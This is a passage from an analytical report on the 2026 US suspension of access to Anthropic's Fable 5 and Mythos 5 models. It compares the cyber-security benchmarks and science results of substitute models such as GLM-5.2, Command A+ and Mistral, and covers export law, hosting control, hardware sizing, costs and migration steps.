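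Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down.

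A team with a backlog like that could lose Mythos 5 for two weeks and still have plenty to do. Weaker models could also help with the repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, customers used it with the older Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Partners who kept Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover, lost even less. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks developed by the security company Irregular, Anthropic reported scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Switching from Mythos 5 to Preview therefore lowered the score by 7.5 points, compared with 20.1 points for switching to Opus 4.8.

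The people who spoke to Bloomberg Government four days after the shutdown were frustrated, but none described specific work that had stopped. Camille Stewart Gloster, the former cyber official, thought defenders had a limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to make full use of these models, and that the order had shortened it. She also warned that a nationality-based ban could split security teams that employ foreign engineers. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought the government did not need to restrict Mythos yet, because understanding a flaw is very different from using it in an attack. Jordan Rae Kelly of FTI Consulting expected the delay to annoy companies, since the sensible ones wanted as much capability as they could get.

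Foreign partners had the most use for a supplier outside the United States. They were still waiting for Mythos 5 in July, after American organisations had regained access.

### How good the Mythos models were

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A defender may need both, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs repair. Most of the independent evidence is about Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, and it is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

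Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the shutdown, combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 months for Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but Epoch AI judged Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

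*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results do not show how it would perform against a well-protected company.

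The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running it.

Curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, is a counterexample. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in its code and raised four false alarms. Several other AI tools had already searched the code, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was much better than they were. This was an unusually hard test, since the earlier searches had probably led to most of the flaws being removed.

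Epoch AI concluded that Preview was about as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Preview's main practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which could save a lot of time for partners with hundreds of reports to check. But partners that only wanted to find ordinary flaws could use other models, as Alex Stamos had also argued.

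### Whether GLM-5.2 matched Mythos

One of those other models was GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Zhipu. According to Asokan's *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 26 June that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) links the claim to the newspaper's reporting and to a test by Semgrep, a company that sells software for finding flaws in code. Semgrep's report on that test, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), compared GLM-5.2 with Opus and GPT-5.5 but did not include Mythos.

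Semgrep tested for a single type of flaw, in which a web application shows a user someone else's records because it never checks whether the user has permission. The models searched real open-source applications for it, and Semgrep scored them with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. If an application has 20 flaws and a model reports 10, of which 7 are real, its precision is 70%, its recall is 35% and its F1 score is about 47%.

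GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus models, while GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Chance may partly explain why the older Opus model beat its successors, since Semgrep warns that this was one task and one run. The harness mattered more than the model. Semgrep's own harness first lists the places in an application where the flaw could occur, and with it GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53%. Semgrep sells this product, so it had an interest in the result.

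A second company, Graphistry, tested models on security investigations. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, tying with some closed models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness.

GLM-5.2 did worse on broader tests. The ExploitBench and CTF-Archive scores in this table come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, which had also issued the directive. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and CTF-Archive is a set of difficult security puzzles. A dash means no score.

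| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's test of finding one type of flaw (F1) | – | 28% | 20% | 39% |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 16.6% | – | 0% |

Semgrep gave one score for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 together. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so its scores measure what the models could do without the restrictions ordinary customers faced. The zero comes from Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), which reports that GLM-5.2 often completed an early stage of a simulated attack but never the whole attack. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a smaller gap, with GLM-5.2 performing about as well as the best closed models released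 four to seven months before it.

A partial substitute therefore existed outside the United States. From 16 June, a foreign company could download GLM-5.2 and use it to look for common flaws in its own code. On Semgrep's test, GLM-5.2 did better than the Claude models that were still available, but the other open-weight models tested did worse, scoring between 17% and 23%. For exploiting flaws or simulating long attacks, no non-American model had come close to Mythos Preview in these tests, and GLM-5.2 was also well behind Opus 4.8.

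In August, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3, an improvement on GLM-5.2, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That score was better than Fable 5's, but Epoch AI had warned in June that the top models were close to the test's maximum score. Semgrep repeated its own test and found that the newest models were catching up with the frontier but had not reached it (Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*).

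### What Cohere could offer security teams

Semgrep, CAISI, Irregular and the UK institute did not include a Cohere model in these comparisons, and Artificial Analysis did not report a security test when it assessed Command A+. Cohere promoted Command A+ for work with company documents and data and North Mini Code for software engineering, but neither for security research. No public evidence shows how well either model would perform in this field.

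Cohere's models might help with some security work. Epoch AI reports that Aisle, an AI security start-up, claims even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Discovering new flaws is harder than recognising known ones, but a small model that can recognise known ones could still be useful for routine checks. A good harness might also improve the models' results, since Semgrep's harness tripled GPT-5.5's score. A security team that ran North Mini Code on its own machines would also avoid having Anthropic's classifiers block legitimate requests.

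The general coding results are less encouraging. Command A+ completed only about 18% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and searching a large program for flaws requires many of the same skills. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which was just below Command A+ on the Intelligence Index, scored 18% on Semgrep's test. Nemotron's score is only a rough guide to how Command A+ would do, because GPT-5.5 was far ahead of both on the index and still scored just 20% without Semgrep's harness. A customer could learn more by running Cohere's models on old versions of its own code, where it already knows the flaws.

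### Expert-level science questions

Artificial Analysis ran Humanity's Last Exam on both Fable 5 and Command A+. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of Fable 5's questions as the fallback model. Even if all of those answers were correct, Fable 5 itself would have earned 44 of its 53 points, four times Command A+'s score.

The fallback matters far more on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 differ by almost 38 points, depending on whether Opus 4.8's answers count.

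| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with fallback | 53% | 93.2% |
| Fable 5, refusals count as wrong | between 44% and 53% | 55.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | under 46% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 91.4% |
| Command A+ | about 11% | about 76% |

Command A+'s scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the GPQA scores for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 come from CAISI. Small differences between the GPQA scores mean little, because three organisations ran the tests.

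By this measure, a developer who called Fable 5 through the API without setting up a fallback would have received fewer correct answers on GPQA than from Command A+, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked so many of the questions. With the fallback, Fable 5 made less than a third as many mistakes as Command A+.

Opus 4.8 was a much better replacement than Command A+ for science questions. Physicists and mathematicians lost more in the shutdown than biologists and chemists, because the classifiers did not cover physics or mathematics and Fable 5 itself had been answering most of their questions. From 16 June, GLM-5.2 was also a better choice than Command A+ for a laboratory that wanted to run a model on its own machines, since it did about as well as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond.

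### Anthropic's biology results

Anthropic's launch post describes biology research that goes well beyond answering questions:

- Protein design. Anthropic's specialists reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Working without human help, it matched or beat skilled people at choosing and running the design software. Nine of 14 target proteins yielded strong candidates for further study.
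- Hypotheses. Anthropic's scientists compared ideas in molecular biology without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.
- Genomics. In more than a week of largely independent work, Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a small model to identify cells that do the same job in different species. It outperformed a model published in the journal *Science* that was 100 times larger.
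- Gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect a virus used to deliver treatments. They did better than specialised protein models on unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics.

Anthropic ran all of this work itself, and no outside group had repeated it by the launch. Scientists may prefer a hypothesis that turns out to be wrong, although another laboratory, working independently, supported one of Mythos 5's ideas about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. The protein candidates still needed much more testing before any could become a drug.

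Customers had hardly any access to these abilities before the shutdown because the programme for life scientists had not opened. The shutdown delayed laboratories that hoped to join it. Nobody has published results for Command A+ on the same tasks. Cohere's search tools could help a biologist find the right papers, but designing proteins or analysing millions of cells takes many steps and a lot of computer work, and Command A+ had done badly on much shorter tasks of that kind.

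## Control of the model and the work of moving to it

Cohere's claim that nobody can cut a customer off is true for customers that run a downloaded model on their own machines, but not for those that use Cohere's API or Model Vault, a service in which Cohere runs dedicated servers for each customer. Current US export rules do not cover published weights such as those of Command A+, but they do cover the chips needed to run them. A displaced customer with a simple workload might have moved it to its own copy of Command A+ in about eleven days, but would have saved money only if it used the model heavily.

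### Who could stop each service

Cohere's API customers send requests to servers that Cohere operates, much as Fable 5's customers did with Anthropic. The *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) lets Cohere suspend access "at any time, for any reason", including when a regulator requires it. Customers still have to pay during a suspension, and they cannot recover the cost of buying a substitute by suing. The standard terms also forbid customers to send personal information other than business contact details, so a bank would need a separate agreement to submit its borrowers' files.

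The API also depends on American companies. Cohere's *Trust Center* lists Google Cloud, in the United States, as its infrastructure provider, along with eight other American suppliers for jobs such as monitoring and email. A US government order to Google could interrupt the API even if Cohere objected. Canada could also stop it, since Cohere has to obey Canadian regulators. A German customer who switched from Anthropic to Cohere's API would still depend on the US government, and would depend on Canada's as well.

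Cohere launched Model Vault in January 2026. Each customer gets its own servers and chips, but Cohere installs, updates and runs the models. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, customers can now choose servers in the United States, the European Union or Canada. Choosing Canada makes an American order harder to enforce, but either Cohere or the data centre's owner can still switch the service off.

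An encrypted version of Model Vault hides prompts and answers from both Cohere and the cloud provider, but it does not help keep the service running. It is available only in the United States so far, and Cohere's *Supported Models* lists North Mini Code but not Command A+.

Customers can host the models themselves in two ways. Anyone can download the weights of Command A+ or North Mini Code from Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Cohere can't revoke as long as the user keeps to its terms. A customer can also sign a contract for a private deployment. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains that the customer receives a licence key, uses it to download packages containing the model and its software, and copies them into its own network. The network can be air-gapped, meaning it has no outside connection. Gomez's claim that Cohere can't revoke the service is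 correct for an air-gapped network, because nobody outside the network can send a command to shut the model down.

Some self-hosted deployments still depend on a cloud provider. Cohere also counts a private area of a commercial cloud as a private deployment, and the clouds it names belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, any of which could close a customer's account. Cohere's search models, Embed 4 and Rerank 4, are proprietary, so a customer's right to use them depends on its contract with Cohere, even if the software would keep working after the contract ended.

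| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's API | Cohere, on Google's US servers | Cohere, Google, the US or Canadian government |
| Model Vault | Cohere, on servers reserved for the customer | Cohere, the cloud provider, a government with power over either |
| Self-hosting in a commercial cloud | The customer | The cloud provider or a government with power over it |
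| Self-hosting on the customer's own machines | The customer | The customer or its own government |

### How far US export law reaches

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. An order this broad was unprecedented.

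Commerce gave two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had taken the opposite position on remote access in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it advised that using software over the internet was not an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) takes this as a sign that the existing law did not clearly cover it.

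Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that Commerce had the authority. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. The best counterargument is that access makes distillation possible. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied with the order within hours. A customer worried about continuity therefore can't rely much on an order's weak legal basis, because a supplier may comply before a court rules.

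The law is clearer on published weights. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the text of the regulation, excludes software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, and lists posting on public websites as an example. The exceptions concern encryption software and files for making guns. Command A+ and North Mini Code fit the exclusion well, but so do American and Chinese models with equally open licences. Commerce could change the regulation, but it could not recall copies that customers had already downloaded. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says open-weight models have so far escaped licensing because of this difficulty.

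Cohere's unpublished models have less protection. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, describes three ways in which a Canadian product can come under US jurisdiction:

- Location. The regulations cover every item in the United States, whoever made it. A copy of Embed 4 on an American server is therefore covered.
- American content. They cover foreign software if controlled American software makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if the destination is one of a few embargoed countries. Suppose a product is worth $1 million and contains $200,000 of controlled American software. A Canadian company could send it to Germany without coming under this rule, but not to Iran.
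- American tools. They cover certain foreign products made with specified American technology, even when the product contains nothing American.

Coming under US jurisdiction does not automatically mean that a company needs a licence. Many covered items can go to most countries without one.

Cohere used Nvidia's software to train Command A+, but the finished weights do not obviously contain any of it, so the rule on American content probably would not apply. The rule on American tools is the greater risk for future models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the tools rule to advanced model weights produced abroad. But it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also included a licence exception for companies based in certain allied countries.

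Command A+ was probably too small for the Diffusion Rule anyway. The rule's threshold was 10^26 training operations, and a common estimate of training computation is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model has 25 billion active parameters, so Cohere would have had to train it on about 670 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Cohere has not disclosed how many tokens it used, but developers of comparable models have typically reported tens of trillions.

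The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

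Chips give the US its clearest leverage over a self-hosting customer, because US export rules apply to American chips anywhere in the world. Model Vault runs on chips from Nvidia and AMD, both American companies, so switching between them would not help. If the US restricted sales to Canada or Germany as it has to China, a customer there could keep using its installed chips but might be unable to replace or add to them. The customer would have years to adapt, whereas Fable 5's users had a few hours.

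Cohere has other ties to the United States. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere and Mistral see the upside*, reports that a sizable share of its workforce and business was there. Its investors include Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce. A minority stake does not let an American investor shut off Cohere's models, and it does not bring Cohere's products under export law. The staff are a more realistic concern, because engineers in the United States who send unpublished model technology to Toronto are exporting it, and Commerce could in principle require a licence. That requirement might delay Cohere's next model but would not stop a copy of Command A+ already running at a bank.

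It is fairly settled that the regulations exclude published software and cover American chips and anything stored on American servers. Whether answering a prompt counts as an export is still disputed. An order against Cohere is conjecture, and there is no public sign that Washington has considered one.

### Fitting the models on the chips

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Quantization makes this easier by storing each parameter with fewer bits. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the memory needed for Command A+ at 4 bits is:

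218 billion × 4 / 8 = 109 billion bytes, or 109 GB

An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two of them hold 160 GB. The table gives the same calculation for other settings, with the minimum number of H100s that Cohere Labs lists for Command A+.

| Model and bits per parameter | Parameters | H100s | Total memory | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+, 16 bits | 436 GB | 8 | 640 GB | 204 GB |
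| Command A+, 8 bits | 218 GB | 4 | 320 GB | 102 GB |
| Command A+, 4 bits | 109 GB | 2 | 160 GB | 51 GB |
| North Mini Code, 16 bits | 60 GB | 1 | 80 GB | 20 GB |
| North Mini Code, 8 bits | 30 GB | 1 | 80 GB | 50 GB |

The model needs the leftover memory to keep track of the text in each request. Long documents and many simultaneous users take up more of it.

The real margin for Command A+ at 4 bits is smaller than 51 GB because Cohere reduced only the sub-networks, known as experts. The published figures make it possible to estimate the size of the rest. Command A+ has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token. If each expert has E billion parameters and the parts that every token uses have R billion, then:

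128E + R = 218

8E + R = 25

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 120E = 193, so E is about 1.6 and R is about 12. The 206 billion parameters in the experts take 103 GB at 4 bits, and the other 12 billion take 24 GB at 16 bits, about 127 GB in total. The 4-bit format also stores scaling factors, which add roughly 13 GB. That leaves about 20 GB on two H100s, which is enough to run the model but not to serve many people with long documents at once. A company with hundreds of regular users would probably want four chips.

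Quantization can also make answers worse. Cohere Labs warns that small errors accumulate when a reasoning model writes a long answer. To limit this, Cohere trained the 4-bit version to imitate the full-precision one, and it reports negligible differences on benchmarks. That is Cohere's own finding, so a customer with long, difficult tasks should compare the two versions before choosing the cheaper hardware.

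### Paying per token or renting chips

Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, requests that fell back to Opus 4.8 still counted towards the bill. Customers paid Anthropic only for the requests they sent, while rented chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses them, so which option is cheaper depends mostly on the volume of use.

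Requests to the policy assistant in the earlier example contain 13,000 input tokens. If each answer is 500 tokens long, Fable 5 would cost 13 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output, or 15.5 cents per request. Two H100s would cost $144 a day at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each, though real prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract.

Model Vault is much more expensive. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* lists Command A+ at $57.50 an hour, or $1,380 a day, and the far smaller North Mini Code at the same price. These prices are from August, so customers in June may have paid a different amount.

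| Requests per day | Fable 5 | Command A+ on two rented H100s | Command A+ in Model Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15.50 | $144 | $1,380 |
| 1,000 | $155 | $144 | $1,380 |
| 10,000 | $1,550 | $144 | $1,380 |

At 100 requests a day, rented chips cost about nine times as much as Fable 5. The two cost the same at about 930 requests a day. At 10,000, the chips cost less than a tenth as much, if two chips can handle the busiest times. Model Vault would save money only above about 8,900 requests a day, although a customer could pause it overnight and pay for fewer hours.

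Someone also has to look after the chips. If that takes a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, it adds about $41 a day and raises the break-even point to about 1,200 requests. Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) describes self-hosting as potentially "prohibitively costly", though Cohere was promoting an alternative.

The tasks in the Intelligence Index are longer and more expensive. Fable 5's average of $3.25 per task would pay for about 32 minutes on two H100s at the assumed price. Artificial Analysis found that leading models spent between 1.5 and 13.5 minutes generating output for each task. If Command A+ took 13.5 minutes, with nothing else running on the two chips, a task would cost about $1.35. But it would also fail many more of the tasks, and a failure can be expensive if an employee then has to do the work.

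### Moving a workload, step by step

A company that decided on the evening of 12 June to move the policy assistant to its own copy of Command A+ would have had to take seven steps.

1. Choose the workload. The company first has to find every program that calls Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises checking model names, aliases and automatic routing, because a tool from another supplier may call the model without the customer realising. The company can then start with a job that Command A+ is likely to do well.
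2. Obtain hardware. Renting two H100s might take a day if a cloud has them available, while buying a server could take months. Downloading about 140 GB of files over a one-gigabit connection takes around 20 minutes. Cohere's *Private deployments* says that setup typically takes less than a day once the customer has signed a contract. Model Vault takes only minutes to set up, but Cohere had a waitlist for its Command models when it launched the service.
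3. Connect the harness. Command A+ runs on vLLM, a free program that serves models through the same kind of interface as OpenAI's API. Code written for Anthropic's API may need an adapter. The 4-bit version also needs a recent release of vLLM and a small Cohere library that separates the model's reasoning and tool commands from its answers.
4. Rewrite the prompts. Instructions that work for Fable 5 may be too long or too vague for Command A+, and the smaller context window may force the company to retrieve fewer pages.
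5. Test the model on the company's own cases. If it answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 3 points. Somebody who knows the policies has to mark the answers.
6. Pass a security review. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking customer contracts, data-handling rules and any regulations for the industry before sending work to another model. Self-hosting makes some of this easier because the data stays inside the company, but the security team also has to approve new servers and software.
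7. Switch over. A careful company would send a small share of requests to the new model first, and keep a way to switch back. Greenberg Traurig also suggests recording when access to the old model ended and which substitute replaced it.

Only a few published figures show how long any of this takes, so most of the durations below are estimates.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
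| Choose the workload | 1 day | 1 week | Estimate |
| Obtain hardware and install the model | 1 day | 3 months | Cohere for the setup, otherwise an estimate |
| Connect the harness | 1 day | 1 week | Estimate |
| Rewrite the prompts | 2 days | 2 weeks | Estimate |
| Test | 3 days | 3 weeks | Estimate |
| Security review | 2 days | 2 months | Estimate |
| Switch over | 1 day | 2 weeks | Estimate |
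| Total | 11 days | about 7 months | |

The quick case assumes a small company with rented chips and people who can work on the move full time. It would have finished on 23 June, about a week before the end of the suspension, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts as 18 days. The slow case is closer to a regulated bank that buys its own servers, though the bank could shorten it by testing the model on rented chips while waiting for delivery. CoreWeave's 90 days with North fall between the two cases, and CoreWeave already owned plenty of chips.

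For most displaced customers, moving to a self-hosted Cohere model was a poor way to get through the suspension, but it made more sense as preparation for another one. A company that had completed the first six steps in advance could switch in about a day. It could keep the weights on an ordinary disk and rent chips only when it needed them, but then a foreign government's order or a shortage might leave it without chips to run the model. Keeping two rented H100s ready all year would cost about $53,000 at the assumed price, and the company would still depend on the chips' owner.

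## The other substitutes and what customers did

Most displaced customers could replace Fable 5 with something better than Cohere's models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest model still on sale, and from 16 June anyone could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that scored only 5 points lower. Cohere was a serious option mainly for customers who would accept neither an American nor a Chinese supplier, and even for them, a model from the French company Mistral did better on most kinds of work. Cohere received many enquiries after the shutdown but has not publicly named a customer that switched from Fable 5. The companies that named their new models chose Chinese ones, mostly to save money.

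### Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5

Opus 4.8 was the easiest model to switch to. Anthropic told users to do so in its error message, and the model ran on the same API and cost half as much per token. Artificial Analysis ranked it first among the models available on 16 June, with GPT-5.5 one point behind. GPT-5.5 was faster, averaging 3.7 minutes per task in the Intelligence Index against 6.4 for Opus 4.8, and cost little more than half as much per task. A team that already had a contract with OpenAI might well have preferred it. Either model was a step down for the longest and hardest jobs. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, for example, Opus 4.8 had scored less than half as much as Fable 5.

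Both models came from American companies, so another order could have cut off access to them too. Gordon raised the possibility of export controls on the best models from OpenAI or Google. Allies could not count on an exemption either. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Models Trying to Replace Fable* (2026), the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly requested an exemption for British nationals and did not get it.

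However, the risk was probably smaller for older models. The directive did not apply to Opus 4.8, so customers could reasonably expect models no longer at the frontier to stay on sale. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, so it seems to have been willing to take the risk.

### Chinese models with open weights

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, the day after the shutdown. Willison (2026) reports that the company published the weights three days later under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with few conditions. Zhipu took advantage of the timing, posting that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the shutdown.

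GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The next best open-weight models scored 44, and Fable 5 scored 60. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that this score placed GLM-5.2 third among all models then available. GLM-5.2 also led PostTrainBench, a test of long coding jobs done by agents. Çelebi (2026), in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance*, reports that it scored 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6%. That is a little over halfway from North Mini Code's 40.2% to Fable 5's 80%.

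GLM-5.2 was still much weaker than Fable 5 on the hardest agent work, as its 5.1% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 later showed. It also accepts only text, so a company with scanned forms would have needed a second model to read them.

The model is hard to self-host. It has about 750 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Command A+, and the published files take up 1.51 terabytes. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would need about 375 GB of memory. Holding them would take at least five H100s, and a company would probably rent a server with eight. At the $3 an hour per GPU assumed earlier, eight H100s cost $576 a day, four times as much as the two that can run Command A+.

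Paying by the token was much cheaper for most customers. The table uses the earlier example of a bank's policy assistant, with 1,000 requests a day. The prices for Mistral and DeepSeek come from Heise's *Mistral AI* and Gordon.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $78 |
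| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | $24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $23 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $20 |
| Command A+ on two rented H100s | – | – | $144 |

The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, though some write longer answers than others. On these figures, Command A+ on rented chips becomes cheaper than GLM-5.2 only above about 7,000 requests a day. A customer with fewer requests would choose Command A+ only if they valued control enough to pay several times more for a weaker model.

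The other Chinese models were less capable than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out since April and scored 44. Gordon puts it at roughly the level of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code was newer, and Moonshot reported a 22% gain over its predecessor on the company's own coding test. The AI Daily Brief reported that programmers who tried it were less enthusiastic. It ranked 19th on the Agent Arena leaderboard, behind five other open models.

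Customers could also combine several weaker models. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers, introduced a product called Fusion that works in three steps:

1. It sends the same request to a panel of models.
2. Another model judges their answers.
3. The service combines the answers into one.

OpenRouter, the seller, reported that in its own test a panel of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash came within 1% of Fable 5 at about half the cost. A panel is easier to use for answering questions than for a long coding job, in which each model would change the same files in different ways.

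### Why some customers ruled out Chinese models

A company that pays a Chinese developer by the token has to send that developer its data. It can avoid this by running the weights itself or paying a host in another country, but it might still hesitate to build a product on a model whose origins are in dispute. Asplund reports in *$100B sovereign AI boom* that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's reasoning abilities through distillation. Some users of GLM-5.2 noticed that it identified itself as Claude, which led to similar suspicions about Zhipu.

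Federal contractors had another reason to be cautious about open models. According to The Information, Washington has little power to stop a company from using them unless the company does business with the government. Foreign governments had their own concerns, including the one Gomez raised about state influence on how a model is trained.

Many American companies were willing to use Chinese models anyway. The AI Daily Brief reported during the shutdown that Microsoft was considering a version of DeepSeek V4, hosted on its own servers, for its Copilot Cowork product.

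### Mistral and Cohere compared

Mistral was Cohere's closest competitor, since it also publishes open weights and sells to governments that worry about American control. Its flagship in June was Mistral Medium 3.5, released at the end of April. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in the week after the shutdown, "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

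The two companies' best models were close on overall ability, but they differed a good deal by task:

| | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | 39.2 | 37 |
| Finished office work (GDPval-AA, version 1) | 1168 | 919 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 39% | 18% |
| Recall without inventing answers (AA-Omniscience, net score) | −37 | −4 |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
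| Parameters used per token | 128 billion | 25 billion |
| Licence | Modified MIT | Apache 2.0 |

Mistral's recall score comes from a later page, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5*, but small changes in the test can't explain a 33-point gap.

Mistral's model was the better choice for agent work. It also beat Cohere's specialised coding model, North Mini Code, on SWE-bench Verified, where Mistral reports 77.6% and Cohere reports 67.6%.

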